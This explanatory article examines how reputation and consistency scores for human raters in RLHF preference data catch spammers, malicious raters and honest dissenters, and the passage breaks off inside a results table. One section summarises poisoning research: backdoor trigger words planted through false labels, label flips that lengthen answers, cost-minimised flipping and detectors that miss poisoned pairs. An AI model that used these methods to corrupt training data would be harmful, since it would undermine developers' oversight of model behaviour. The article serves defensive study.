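# Tracking rater reputation and consistency to detect adversarial annotators in human preference data

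## How preference data is collected and why raters are scored

Preference data consists of human judgments about which of two responses from an AI model is better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, train on it so that the models give answers people like. This training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that the raters who make these judgments are in practice paid workers, often in crowdwork or contractor arrangements. Some raters answer carelessly, and a few may answer falsely on purpose. One defence is to give each rater a reputation score based on their record, then discount or drop the labels of raters who score badly. However, a rater can also score badly by honestly disagreeing with everyone else.

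### From one choice to a trained model

A preference label consists of a prompt, two responses and a record of which one the rater chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many chatbots. Asked who the South African president is, the model Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The rater prefers GPT-4's answer, but the label doesn't record whether that was for the correct name, the caveat or the greater length.

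Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers. Next they collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them, usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the reward. Finally they adjust the fine-tuned model so that its answers earn higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In this last stage the reward model scores every new answer in place of the raters, so a mistake it learned from their labels can affect answers to prompts well beyond the ones they mislabeled. Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the labels, but false labels are no less of a problem for them.

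The link between labels and rewards is normally the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two responses have equal rewards, a rater has a 50% chance of choosing either one. A reward gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of preferring the response with the higher reward, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

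Under the same formula, each label pulls on the estimated gap with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model currently assigns to that choice. At a gap of 3, a vote for the better response has a strength of about 0.05 and a vote for the worse response about 0.95, roughly twenty times as much. Each label from a rater who picks clear losers therefore moves the rewards more than a label from one who picks clear winners. The formula also has no term for who voted, so unless developers add one, a choice made without reading counts as much as the same choice made after ten minutes of thought.

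In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite reports of label noise above 20% in many preference datasets, along with studies in which models performed worse as noisy or flipped labels increased. They also say that developers often treat the labels as a gold standard anyway, partly because mistakes are hard to find in so much data.

### Four kinds of rater

A careful rater reads both responses and records a real preference. A spammer answers without doing the task, usually to earn more per hour. A malicious rater gives false judgments in order to change the result. An honest dissenter does the task as sincerely as the careful rater but often disagrees with the majority. People can move between these types. A careful rater who is tired, or who doesn't know enough to judge a medical question, temporarily produces labels much like a spammer's.

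Statistical models of raters tend to distinguish only three of the four types. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a reliability parameter for each rater, which is 1 for an ideal rater, 0 for a spammer and −1 for an adversarial one. At a reward gap of 1, these raters choose the better response 73%, 50% and 27% of the time. The model does not represent honest dissenters separately, so a rater whose sincere taste runs against the estimated rewards also gets a negative reliability value.

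Suppose a large pool of raters judges eight pairs of responses, and on seven of the eight, most raters prefer the longer response.

| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Matches with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the pool | A | B | A | B | B | A | A | B | – |
| Careful rater | A | B | A | A | B | A | A | B | 7 of 8 |
| Spammer | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | 4 of 8 |
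| Honest dissenter | B | A | B | A | A | B | A | A | 1 of 8 |
| Malicious rater | B | A | B | A | A | B | A | A | 1 of 8 |

The spammer always clicks on the left-hand response. The dissenter likes short answers and always picks the shorter one. The malicious rater tries to make the model less helpful by voting for whichever response he thinks is worse, except on pair 7, where he votes honestly to look less suspicious. The last two rows are identical, so no calculation on these votes can separate the two raters, whose motives the votes don't record. Separating them requires information from outside these votes, such as a question with a known answer or a record of how the rater behaves elsewhere.

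### Other raters, known answers, and the rater's own past

Every method of scoring a rater compares the rater's labels with a reference, usually other people's labels on the same items, answers known in advance, or the rater's own earlier labels.

Raw agreement with other people is misleading, since two people who flip coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

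Two raters who agree on 80% of items where chance alone would give 50% have a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and systematic opposition gives a negative number. The chance term depends on each rater's habits. If both choose the left-hand response 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of items by chance, so 80% agreement gives a kappa slightly below zero. Measured against the majority in the table of votes, the careful rater has a kappa of 0.75, the spammer 0, and the dissenter and the malicious rater −0.75 each.

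Agreement in actual preference data is well below the careful rater's figure. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, judge 720 comparisons from a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic, with two people judging each comparison. The two raters agreed 59% of the time, with a weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, of 0.40. Some of the disagreement came from raters who had no preference; in 19% of cases the two chose opposite responses. The annotators were trained volunteers or close to it, not anonymous pieceworkers, so a kappa of 0.4 is weak evidence of cheating. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that agreement can also be misleadingly high, because raters who work under the same stressful conditions could drift in the same direction, and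 checking them against each other would not reveal it. They propose to test this hypothesis.

Gold questions, which are items with known answers mixed in among the ordinary ones, can be used to score a rater without relying on other raters. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) say that a good gold question has a nearly certain answer and a format that does not reveal it is a test. They propose finding such questions by taking the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the human label in over 90% of the most confident tenth of comparisons. They then compared these disguised questions with ones that openly tell the rater to select the first option, using 90 raters recruited through the site Prolific. Raters who passed the disguised questions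 did better on the remaining items than raters who failed them, and the gap was wider than with the open instructions.

Testing raters on questions with certain answers looks like a sound way to catch spammers, though it takes effort, since a reasonable set has between a few tens and a hundred questions. It is also the measure least likely to penalize a dissenter, who may prefer short answers but presumably still marks an answer wrong if it names the wrong president. It will catch a malicious rater who lies indiscriminately, but not one who lies only on the topic he cares about and answers easy questions honestly. If a machine chooses the questions, their answers are certain only according to a model that learned from earlier raters, and a dissenter might fail for disagreeing with those raters.

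The remaining yardstick is self-consistency: show the rater some items twice and count how often the two labels match. *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes this for preference data because it never asks whether one person's taste matches another's. In its model a rater treats a share η of the items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Even a careful rater sometimes wavers, which the quantity δ captures, and the chance that two labels on the same item match is

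1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

A rater who chooses at random matches 50% of the time, while a rater with η = 0.9 and δ = 0.1 matches about 90% of the time, so the two are easy to tell apart.

The argument assumes that δ is small, but there is some evidence that it isn't always. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response only 68% of the time. The figure was 59% when they had first called a response only "slightly better". If all ten were fully careful, 68% implies a δ of 0.64. The sample is tiny, and three days is longer than the gap between repeats within one working session. Still, if honest raters match themselves about 68% of the time, a handful of repeats is not enough to judge a rater, because a coin-flipper scores seven or more out of ten about 17% of the time. Self-consistency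 also can't help with the hardest distinction, between the dissenter and the malicious rater in the table, because both would repeat their own choices faithfully.

### The one-coin model

Agreement among raters can be used to rank them and, with a simple assumption about how people err, to estimate each rater's accuracy even when nobody knows the right answers. The simplest such assumption is the one-coin model. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) defines it as a model in which a rater gives the correct label with a fixed probability p, whatever the item. *Streaming Bayesian Inference for Crowdsourced Classification* (2019) treats it as the two-answer variant of a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979.

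Suppose two raters with p = 0.6 vote for response A and one rater with p = 0.9 votes for B. Each vote for A multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5, for a combined factor of 2.25, while the vote for B multiplies the odds in favour of B by 9. If both responses were equally likely to be right before the votes, B is right with probability 80%, even though it lost the vote two to one. A vote from a spammer with p = 0.5 has a factor of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged. A rater with p = 0.1 is as useful as one with p = 0.9, as long as the analyst knows to reverse the votes.

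An iterative procedure estimates the probabilities. It takes the majority vote as a first estimate of each answer, scores each rater against those estimates, weights the votes by the scores to get new estimates, and repeats until nothing changes. This requires most raters to be better than chance. If a majority voted the wrong way, the same data would fit equally well with every answer reversed. Fuller versions replace p with a confusion matrix, which records how often a rater gives each answer for each true answer. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies these matrices to preference labels.

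### Why preferences are harder to check than facts

These scoring methods come from work on tasks such as labelling images, where a picture either contains a cat or doesn't. In the one-coin model, p is the probability that a rater gives the right answer, but many preference comparisons have no right answer.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Raters disagreed about the better response on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding cases where everyone was neutral or nearly so. The weighted kappas were 0.268 and 0.389, respectively. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the disagreements by cause. Over 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold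 or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Errors in a response contributed to 14% of disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters, and agreed only moderately with each other on the sorting (kappas just under 0.6). Still, the findings strongly suggest that most disagreement is not carelessness.

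Agreement between raters also reveals less about how careful they are when preferences are closely divided. If 60% of people prefer response A, two perfectly careful raters agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, barely more than the 50% expected from two raters choosing at random. *How Humans Help LLMs* calculates how many labels an inspector would have to check to tell a committed rater from a half-hearted one, on the optimistic assumption that the inspector knows what share of the population prefers each response. Three of four real datasets required between 100 and 500 labels per rater. The fourth, where most preferences were clear, required far fewer. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, that means checking a few hundred every week, and a company that can afford this could have the inspectors do the labelling instead.

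A company also cannot judge its raters by how well the trained model turns out. It pools labels from many raters, often with machine-generated data, so a poor result does not show which raters were responsible.

Collecting one label per comparison lets a company cover more prompts on the same budget, and *How Humans Help LLMs* describes this as the standard setup. But when no one else has judged a rater's items, the company can compare that rater with others only indirectly, through a reward model fitted to everyone's labels. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that such models discount minority views. Checking raters is even harder when chatbot users rate answers to their own prompts, because the company can neither plant gold questions nor ask for repeat judgments, as Cai and Li (2025) observe in *Users as Annotators*.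 Outside researchers often cannot compare raters at all, since public datasets do not reliably include rater IDs, and the original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs on which raters disagreed most.

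## What dishonest raters can do to a trained model

A company deciding how much to spend on catching malicious raters needs to know how many false labels it takes to change a model. To estimate this, researchers poison a preference dataset by falsifying a share of its labels, then compare a model trained on the poisoned data with one trained on the original labels.

### How few false labels are enough

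*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated a rater who wants a chatbot to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger word and to behave normally otherwise. The study used an Anthropic dataset in which the same person wrote the prompt and judged the two responses. When 0.5% of the data (212 conversations) was false, the reward model's accuracy at scoring the safe response above the harmful one fell from 75% to 44% on prompts with the trigger. With 4% false, it fell to about 30%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts held steady even with 10% false, so a routine test would not have detected the problem.

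The finished chatbot was harder to corrupt, partly because raters don't directly influence the last stage of training. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the trigger worked reliably only when around 5% of the data was false, although less was enough when training ran longer or the false labels all concerned one harmful topic.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Large Language Models*, studied a rater with less power, who could change labels but not write prompts. The rater wanted the model to give longer answers, which cost more because companies commonly charge by length. With 5% of the labels flipped, the chatbot gave longer answers than the version trained on unaltered labels on 73% of test prompts, and the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or pieces of words). The share of harmful answers rose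 only from 7.4% to 9.9%. Flipping 1% of the labels failed, and 3% was the smallest share that worked.

*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a log-linear effect in PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark for attacks of this type. This means that each doubling of the share of false labels adds about the same amount of damage, so the earliest false labels do the most damage. Rando and Tramèr's reward models loosely fit this pattern, since the first 0.5% of false labels lowered accuracy by 31 points and the next 3.5% lowered it by only another 14.

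The harm also depends on which labels are false. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) flipped a carefully chosen 0.5% of the labels, roughly 500, in a set of about 102,000 comparisons. The safety score of a small reward model dropped from 92.3 to 83.1, and that of a larger one from 94.9 to 86.9. Flipping ten times as many labels at random left both safety scores within a point of their original values, though it lowered the scores for ordinary chat by about five points. A spammer's errors are close to random, so a spammer probably does far less harm to safety per label than a malicious rater who chooses well. However, Shi and colleagues tested only reward models, and Rando and Tramèr's results suggest that some of the damage would not reach a chatbot.

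In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (November 2025), Kusaka, Saito and colleagues asked how few labels an attacker would need to flip to produce a given change. They proved upper and lower bounds on this number, which depends on the reward model's features, the quantities it computes about each response and combines into a score. When a dataset has many more comparisons than the model has features, different sets of false labels can produce the same reward model, and some of those sets are smaller than others.

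They then took an attack that flipped 5% of the labels and looked for an equivalent that needed fewer flips. On a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons it needed 8–13% fewer, and on one of about 161,000 it needed 20–30% fewer, which brings 5% down to between 3.5% and 4%. On a dataset of 3,820 comparisons it needed just as many. The reduced attack was also weaker on the largest dataset. One model's answers had become 55% longer under the original attack but only 27% longer under the reduced one. The theory assumes a rater who sees the whole labelled dataset and knows how the reward model works, so even an attacker with that knowledge would have avoided less than a third of the flips here.

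In all of these studies except Rando and Tramèr's, where the rater writes the prompts, the attacker can pick labels from anywhere in the dataset. Real raters judge only the pairs the company assigns to them, so a lone rater would probably need accomplices or more false labels than the percentages suggest. Even so, one person could label the number of comparisons involved. Five percent of Rando and Tramèr's data is about 2,100 comparisons, or two weeks' work for someone who labels 1,000 a week. Three percent of the 330,000 comparisons in the dataset that Wang and colleagues used would take the same person about ten weeks. Capping the share of labels that any one rater can contribute looks like a simple precaution.

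### Looking for false pairs instead of false raters

A company could also ignore the raters and search the data for suspicious pairs. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Alignment Illusion* on BadReward, an attack on models that generate images from text. The attack makes the model add an unrequested element when a prompt contains a certain word, such as drawing a bald man when the prompt mentions a CEO. With 2% of the pairs poisoned, the unrequested element appeared in up to 97% of the images, although the attack failed at one of its six goals on one of the two image models.

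In the version of the attack that Duan and colleagues used to test detection, the malicious person supplies the images and honest raters label them. The images look normal to people but not to the software that scores them. The researchers tested six statistical detectors, each set to raise a false alarm on 5% of clean pairs. Flagging pairs at random at that rate would find 5% of the poisoned pairs. The detectors based on a reward model's scores found at most 8.6%. The best of the six, which looked for unusual images, found 23.8%, but that figure may be inflated because the clean and poisoned images came from different generators.

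Suppose 200 of 10,000 pairs are poisoned. A detector with an 8.6% hit rate flags about 17 of them along with 490 clean pairs, so about 29 of every 30 flags are false alarms. Deleting the flagged pairs would remove those 490 clean pairs and leave about 183 poisoned pairs in the data.

Checking the raters against each other would not have helped. Duan and colleagues showed 120 of the poisoned pairs to three people each, without telling them which image was which. The panel chose the image the attacker wanted in 92% of pairs and reported fewer than 1% as odd. These raters are honest, so their records would show no sign of the attack, and a reputation score might even penalise the few who disagreed. In this case it would be more useful to track whoever supplied the images.

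This is much weaker evidence about raters who lie about ordinary pairs. A false label on an ordinary pair may contradict what most people would choose, in which case a second opinion can expose it. A signal too weak to judge one pair can also be strong enough to judge a rater when pooled over many labels. As a hypothetical example, if the 8.6% detector worked equally well on a lying rater's labels, it would flag about 50 of an honest rater's 1,000 labels, and rarely more than 65. It would flag about 86 if a rater lied on all 1,000, which is well above the honest range, but only about 54 if the rater lied on 100, which is within that range. Pooling the evidence by rater therefore works against someone who always lies, but much less well against someone who lies only on the labels that matter.

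A company that can't find the false labels can still limit how much damage any of them can do. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) propose a way to do this for direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on the labels without a reward model. Before training, they calculate how far reversing each label would push the model. The size of this push doesn't depend on which response the rater chose, so they don't have to guess who lied. They then drop the K response pairs whose reversal would push the model furthest, where K is the largest number of false labels the company expects.

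For example, suppose flipping each of five pairs would push the model by 9, 8, 2, 1 and 1, and a malicious rater can flip any two. Without the defence, he can push the model by 17, but once the company has dropped the two most sensitive pairs, he can push it by at most 3. A milder version of the defence keeps every pair but gives the sensitive ones less weight.

Even when no rater lies, the defence drops the pairs whose responses differ most in their features, so the company loses honest labels on those comparisons. The company also has to guess K. The mathematical guarantees cover a simplified class of models, and beyond that class Yang and colleagues have only preliminary experiments with small models.

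### Raters who exaggerate

A rater can distort a model without meaning to harm it. For example, a rater who prefers short answers may suspect that most other raters prefer long ones, and so exaggerate their own preference in their ratings.

Raters can exaggerate a preference even though each label records only a choice, because the Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how regularly a rater acts on it. Suppose one response is slightly shorter than another, by 0.3 on some scale. If a rater gives brevity a weight of 1, the reward gap is 0.3 and the rater has a 57% chance of picking the shorter response. With a weight of 10, the gap is 3 and the chance is 95%. A rater can therefore imitate a weight of 10 by picking the shorter response almost every time. This also makes the rater more self-consistent, so the exaggerator would look unusually careful on a test with repeated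 items.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a training method can remove raters' incentive to lie. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters report. Two published methods for combining different people's preferences are not strategyproof. One maximises the raters' average satisfaction, and the other maximises the satisfaction of the least satisfied rater.

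Their example for the averaging method has two raters and two possible responses. Rater 1 cares only about humour and rater 2 only about brevity. Response A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while response B scores 0.75 on humour and 0 on brevity.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2, honest | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total when both are honest | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Rater 1, pretending to dislike brevity | 0 | 0.75 |
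| Total after the lie | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The method picks A when both raters are honest, but B when rater 1 pretends to dislike brevity. The switch raises rater 1's real satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75 and cuts rater 2's from 0.5 to 0.

In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the averaging method's result "almost arbitrarily bad". In the proof, every rater but one wants response A. That rater very slightly prefers B, which also has a quality that nobody cares about, including him. He claims to care about that quality as strongly as the method allows, so B wins and everyone else gets nothing. The example is extreme because the others' preferences are so mild that one rater's exaggerated claim just outweighs all of them together. It proves that the method offers no protection in general, but it doesn't show how much damage to expect from a typical exaggerator.

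A cleverer method can't simply fix this. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections, a voting rule with at least three possible winners either is open to strategic voting or lets one voter decide the outcome. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that training on preferences has the same problem. In the worst case, a fully strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of raters. With five raters, that limit is a fifth, and collecting more labels doesn't raise it.

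### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore accept a method that is only approximately strategyproof, and build it on the median. Suppose five raters' labels imply that they weight brevity at 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 10. The mean is 2.8, far more than four of the five want, while the median is 1.0. If the last rater claimed a weight of 100, the mean would rise to 20.8 and the median would stay at 1.0. The median could exceed the highest honest weight only if at least three of the five raters exaggerated, so it offers no protection against a dishonest majority, or against one person with enough accounts on a public voting site.

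Using the median limits each rater's influence without requiring anyone to decide whether the fifth rater is lying or really does love short answers. The rater also doesn't lose standing, as they would under a reputation penalty. The drawback is that a sincere 10 counts for no more than a sincere 1.1, so an honest dissenter still has a vote, but feeling more strongly doesn't give it more weight.

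The full method fits a separate reward function to each rater's labels, with a margin of error. It takes the median weight for each feature across raters, then picks the model that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins. The most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels per rater, so quadrupling the labels per rater halves the possible gain.

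This guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Each rater's reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and each rater's comparisons must cover the whole range of ways the model might end up behaving. Each feature must also be able to vary independently of the others. For example, a chatbot would have to be able to give shorter answers without making them less detailed, which is often impossible.

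The method also needs many labels. Its estimation error can grow as k√(d/n), so a company that doubles the number of raters needs four times as many labels from each of them to keep the same bound. Reward models have thousands of features, and the smallest model that Kusaka and colleagues tested had 3,072. With that many features and 1,000 labels per rater, √(d/n) is about 1.75, so the guarantee is probably very weak. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how the method would perform on a real chatbot.

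They also argue that with more raters the median approaches the mean, so the method comes close to maximising average satisfaction. That is plausible when tastes are spread evenly around the average, but not when they are lopsided. If 30% of raters give brevity a weight of 1 and the other 70% give it 0, the mean is 0.3 and the median is 0, however many people take part. A sincere minority that cares about something most people are indifferent to would have no effect on the model.

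## Penalising raters who conflict with the majority

A more common defence than taking the median is to look for raters who keep disagreeing with everyone else, and remove them.

### Counting matches with the majority

The simplest filter counts how often each rater's labels match the majority's. Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) used one in *Brexit Means Brexit*, a study of political opinion on Reddit. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label posts as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither, with eight workers per post. Each worker had already completed at least 1,000 tasks and had an approval rate of at least 98% from earlier employers. Even so, the first two full batches of 1,000 posts showed much less agreement than the best trial run, and a few prolific workers were found to be labelling without reading. Rizoiu and colleagues explain that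 many employers avoid rejecting bad work because workers can review them, so workers who cheat can keep a high approval rate.

They therefore gave each worker a new score, the share of the worker's labels that matched the majority of the other seven people who labelled the same post. They removed everyone who scored under 25% and collected new labels for the affected posts. Average agreement with the majority label rose from 0.746 to 0.866 in one batch and from 0.710 to 0.908 in the other. For later batches they admitted only workers who had given at least 20 labels and scored at least 50%.

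Those figures are inflated because they leave out every post on which fewer than five of the eight workers agreed. The share of posts left out also rose, from 28% to 34% in one batch and from 57% to 68% in the other. Over all posts, agreement rose from 0.671 to 0.757 and from 0.597 to 0.716. Agreement is also a weak measure of this filter's success, since removing workers who disagree with the majority usually raises it whether or not they were cheating.

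The 25% threshold is also poorly suited to catching spammers. A worker who picks one of three labels at random matches the majority about a third of the time. That worker has only a 15% chance of scoring under 25% over 20 labels, and almost no chance over several hundred. A worker who always answers "neither" would match the majority even more often, because 78% of the posts in the final dataset have that label. The rule mainly catches people who disagree with the majority more often than random guessing would.

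Preference labels have only two options, so a spammer who chooses at random matches the majority half the time and easily passes a low agreement threshold. The spammer who always clicked on the left-hand response matched the majority on four of eight pairs, while the honest dissenter who liked short answers matched it on one. A 25% threshold would therefore remove the dissenter and keep the spammer. Raising the threshold above 50% would catch the spammer, but the dissenter would still fail, along with people whose tastes are only mildly unusual.

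### Soft and hard penalties

A simple count also treats all disagreements alike, penalising a rater in a minority of four out of nine as much as one who disagrees with all eight others. In *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* (2014), Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman proposed two penalties that account for the size of each side. They analysed these more fully in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (2017). Both penalties ignore comparisons on which everyone agrees, since these don't help tell raters apart.

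The soft penalty assigns a total of 1 to each side of a disputed comparison, split equally among the raters on that side. A rater who is alone on one side receives a penalty of 1, and a rater who agrees with three others receives 1/4. A rater's score is their average penalty over the disputed comparisons they judged.

Suppose five raters judge the same four comparisons. Three are careful and prefer the longer response each time. The fourth is a spammer who always picks A, the left-hand response, and the fifth is an honest dissenter who always picks the shorter response.

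| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Soft penalty | Hard penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rater 1 | A | A | A | B | 0.27 | 1 or 2 |
| Careful rater 2 | A | A | A | B | 0.27 | 1 or 2 |
| Careful rater 3 | A | A | A | B | 0.27 | 1 or 2 |
| Spammer | A | A | A | A | 0.31 | 1 or 2 |
| Honest dissenter | B | B | B | A | 0.88 | 3 |

On each of the first three comparisons, the dissenter disagrees with the other four raters and receives a penalty of 1, while they receive 1/4 each. On the fourth, the dissenter and the spammer agree and receive 1/2 each, while the careful raters receive 1/3 each. The dissenter's average penalty is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 0.88, and the spammer's is (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2)/4 = 0.31. The spammer's penalty is low here partly because the majority happened to prefer the left-hand response three times out of four.

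Under the hard penalty, one rater on each side pays the whole charge, and a rater's score is the total rather than the average. The algorithm chooses who pays so as to spread the charges as evenly as it can. It counts a rater's first charge as costing 1, the second 2, the third 3 and so on, and looks for the assignment with the lowest total cost. (The technical name for this assignment is an optimal semi-matching.)

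The example has eight charges, two for each comparison. The dissenter must take three of them, because nobody else is on that side in the first three comparisons. The charge for side A of the fourth comparison could go to either the dissenter or the spammer. It goes to the spammer, because a first charge for the spammer adds only 1 to the total being minimised, while a fourth for the dissenter would add 4. Four charges remain for the majority sides. The total is lowest when one of the four raters other than the dissenter ends up with two charges and the rest with one each, but nothing determines which of them gets two. A careful rater may therefore end up with a worse score than the spammer.

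In their tests, Jagabathula and colleagues removed the rater with the highest penalty, recalculated everyone else's and repeated. In this example, the dissenter is removed first under either penalty. The first three comparisons then become unanimous and drop out of the calculation. On the fourth, the spammer is now alone in their answer, with a soft penalty of 1 against 1/3 for each careful rater, and would be removed next. The procedure finds the spammer, but only after removing a rater who did the task honestly.

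### What the theorems require

Jagabathula and colleagues proved several results about the soft penalty. For all of these results, they assumed that every rater judges the same number of comparisons, every comparison gets the same number of raters, and the company assigns raters at random. They also assumed that honest raters follow the one-coin model, in which each rater has a fixed accuracy.

If nobody is malicious or spamming and average accuracy is above 50%, more accurate raters have lower penalties on average.

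A second theorem adds raters who always give the same answer. Honest raters then have lower average penalties only if two conditions hold. First, the share of raters who are honest, multiplied by their average accuracy, must exceed 1/2. An honest majority isn't always enough. If 60% of raters are honest and they are right 80% of the time, the product is only 0.48. The second condition is harder to meet when the fixed answer is correct more often. A company can keep the fixed answer correct about half the time by shuffling which response appears on the left.

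Under the theorem, with five raters per comparison and shuffled responses, about 75% of raters must be honest if honest raters are 80% accurate. If honest raters are only 60% accurate, about 96% must be honest.

Rater accuracy on preference data can be low even in a well-run project, because Jagabathula and colleagues define the true answer to a subjective question as "the population's majority opinion". If 60% of people prefer response A, a group of sincere raters is only 60% accurate. On comparisons that divide people this evenly, raters who always press the same button would have lower average penalties than honest raters once they made up more than about 4% of the pool.

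Another theorem shows that, under the soft penalty, the share of button-pressers whom the algorithm mistakes for honest raters shrinks to zero as the pool of raters grows, provided the number of labels per rater grows with the logarithm of the number of raters. Going from 100 raters to 10,000 therefore only doubles the labels needed from each, but that number can be large to begin with. With 80% of raters honest, 80% accuracy and five raters per comparison, the average penalty is 0.342 for an honest rater and 0.367 for a button-presser. To guarantee that the algorithm mistakes no more than 5% of button-pressers for honest raters, the paper's formula requires about 6,000 labels per rater, even in an unlimited pool. The formula is cautious, so fewer would probably be enough in practice.

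Collecting more labels doesn't protect an honest rater whose accuracy is low. Jagabathula and colleagues give an example in which some honest raters are always right and the others always wrong. Those who are always wrong have higher average penalties than the button-pressers, so any threshold that catches the button-pressers catches them too. The paper's defence is that these raters really do have low accuracy, which is a good answer if the task is to say whether a picture contains a cat. But when the majority's opinion is treated as the truth, a rater with a consistent minority taste is always wrong by definition, and collecting more of their labels only makes their removal more certain.

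### Raters who work together

The soft penalty is lower when more raters give the same answer, so attackers can reduce their penalties by answering alike. Suppose 100 honest raters judge 1,000 comparisons, with three raters per comparison, and never make a mistake. Someone then opens four fake accounts and has all four give the wrong answer on every comparison. On each comparison, an honest rater receives a penalty of 1/3 and a fake account receives 1/4. Removing the four raters with the highest penalties would remove four honest people, and a majority vote would get every comparison wrong.

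Honest raters outnumber the fake accounts 25 to 1 in the pool, but the fake accounts outvote them four to three on each comparison. An attack like this suits a public site where people choose what to judge. A company that assigns comparisons at random would almost never give the same one to all four accounts.

The hard penalty does much better here because it adds up each rater's penalties. The wrong side's 1,000 penalties are split among only four accounts, so each receives 250, while the right side's 1,000 are spread over 100 people, who receive about ten each. Jagabathula and colleagues use these totals to choose answers as well as to score raters. For each comparison, they accept the answer of whichever of the two penalised raters has the lower total. If honest raters never err, k attackers can spoil at most as many comparisons as the total number of penalties the 2k most heavily penalised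 honest raters would receive. With about ten penalties per honest rater, the four fake accounts could spoil at most about 80 of the 1,000 comparisons, whatever answers they gave.

The 2014 paper assumes that honest raters never make mistakes, and the reviews published alongside it by NIPS, a machine-learning conference, include two objections to this assumption. The 2017 version allows a share of honest raters to make mistakes, but its limit on the damage is weaker.

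Some damage is unavoidable for any method that uses only the labels. Suppose an honest rater answers A, B, A on three comparisons, and an attacker sees these answers and replies B, A, B. The labels would look the same if the right answers were B, A, B and the raters' roles were swapped, so a method can only guess which rater is honest. Jagabathula and colleagues extend the argument to k attackers, who can make themselves indistinguishable from k honest raters by reversing their answers. In the worst case, any method then gets wrong at least half of the comparisons that had no honest raters other than those k.

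How much this matters depends on how many honest raters judge each comparison. With three honest raters on each, six attackers can be sure of spoiling only one comparison. But preference datasets often have just one rater per comparison. If an attacker could see and reverse all the answers of someone who had judged 1,000 comparisons alone, any method might get 500 of them wrong. A company can make this attack very difficult by hiding raters' answers from each other and deciding who judges what.

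Two sincere raters can produce the same pattern as an attack. If one always prefers the longer response and the other always prefers the shorter, their labels are exact opposites. A penalty algorithm would remove whichever of them fewer other raters agree with.

### Tests on real datasets

Jagabathula and colleagues tried both penalties on five crowdsourced datasets with known answers. They removed between one and ten raters, then measured how accurately six methods recovered the right answers from the remaining labels. The hard penalty did better overall. The results below are for the hard penalty with simple majority voting.

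| Task | Raters | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Raters removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 164 | 91.9% | 92.5% | 3 |
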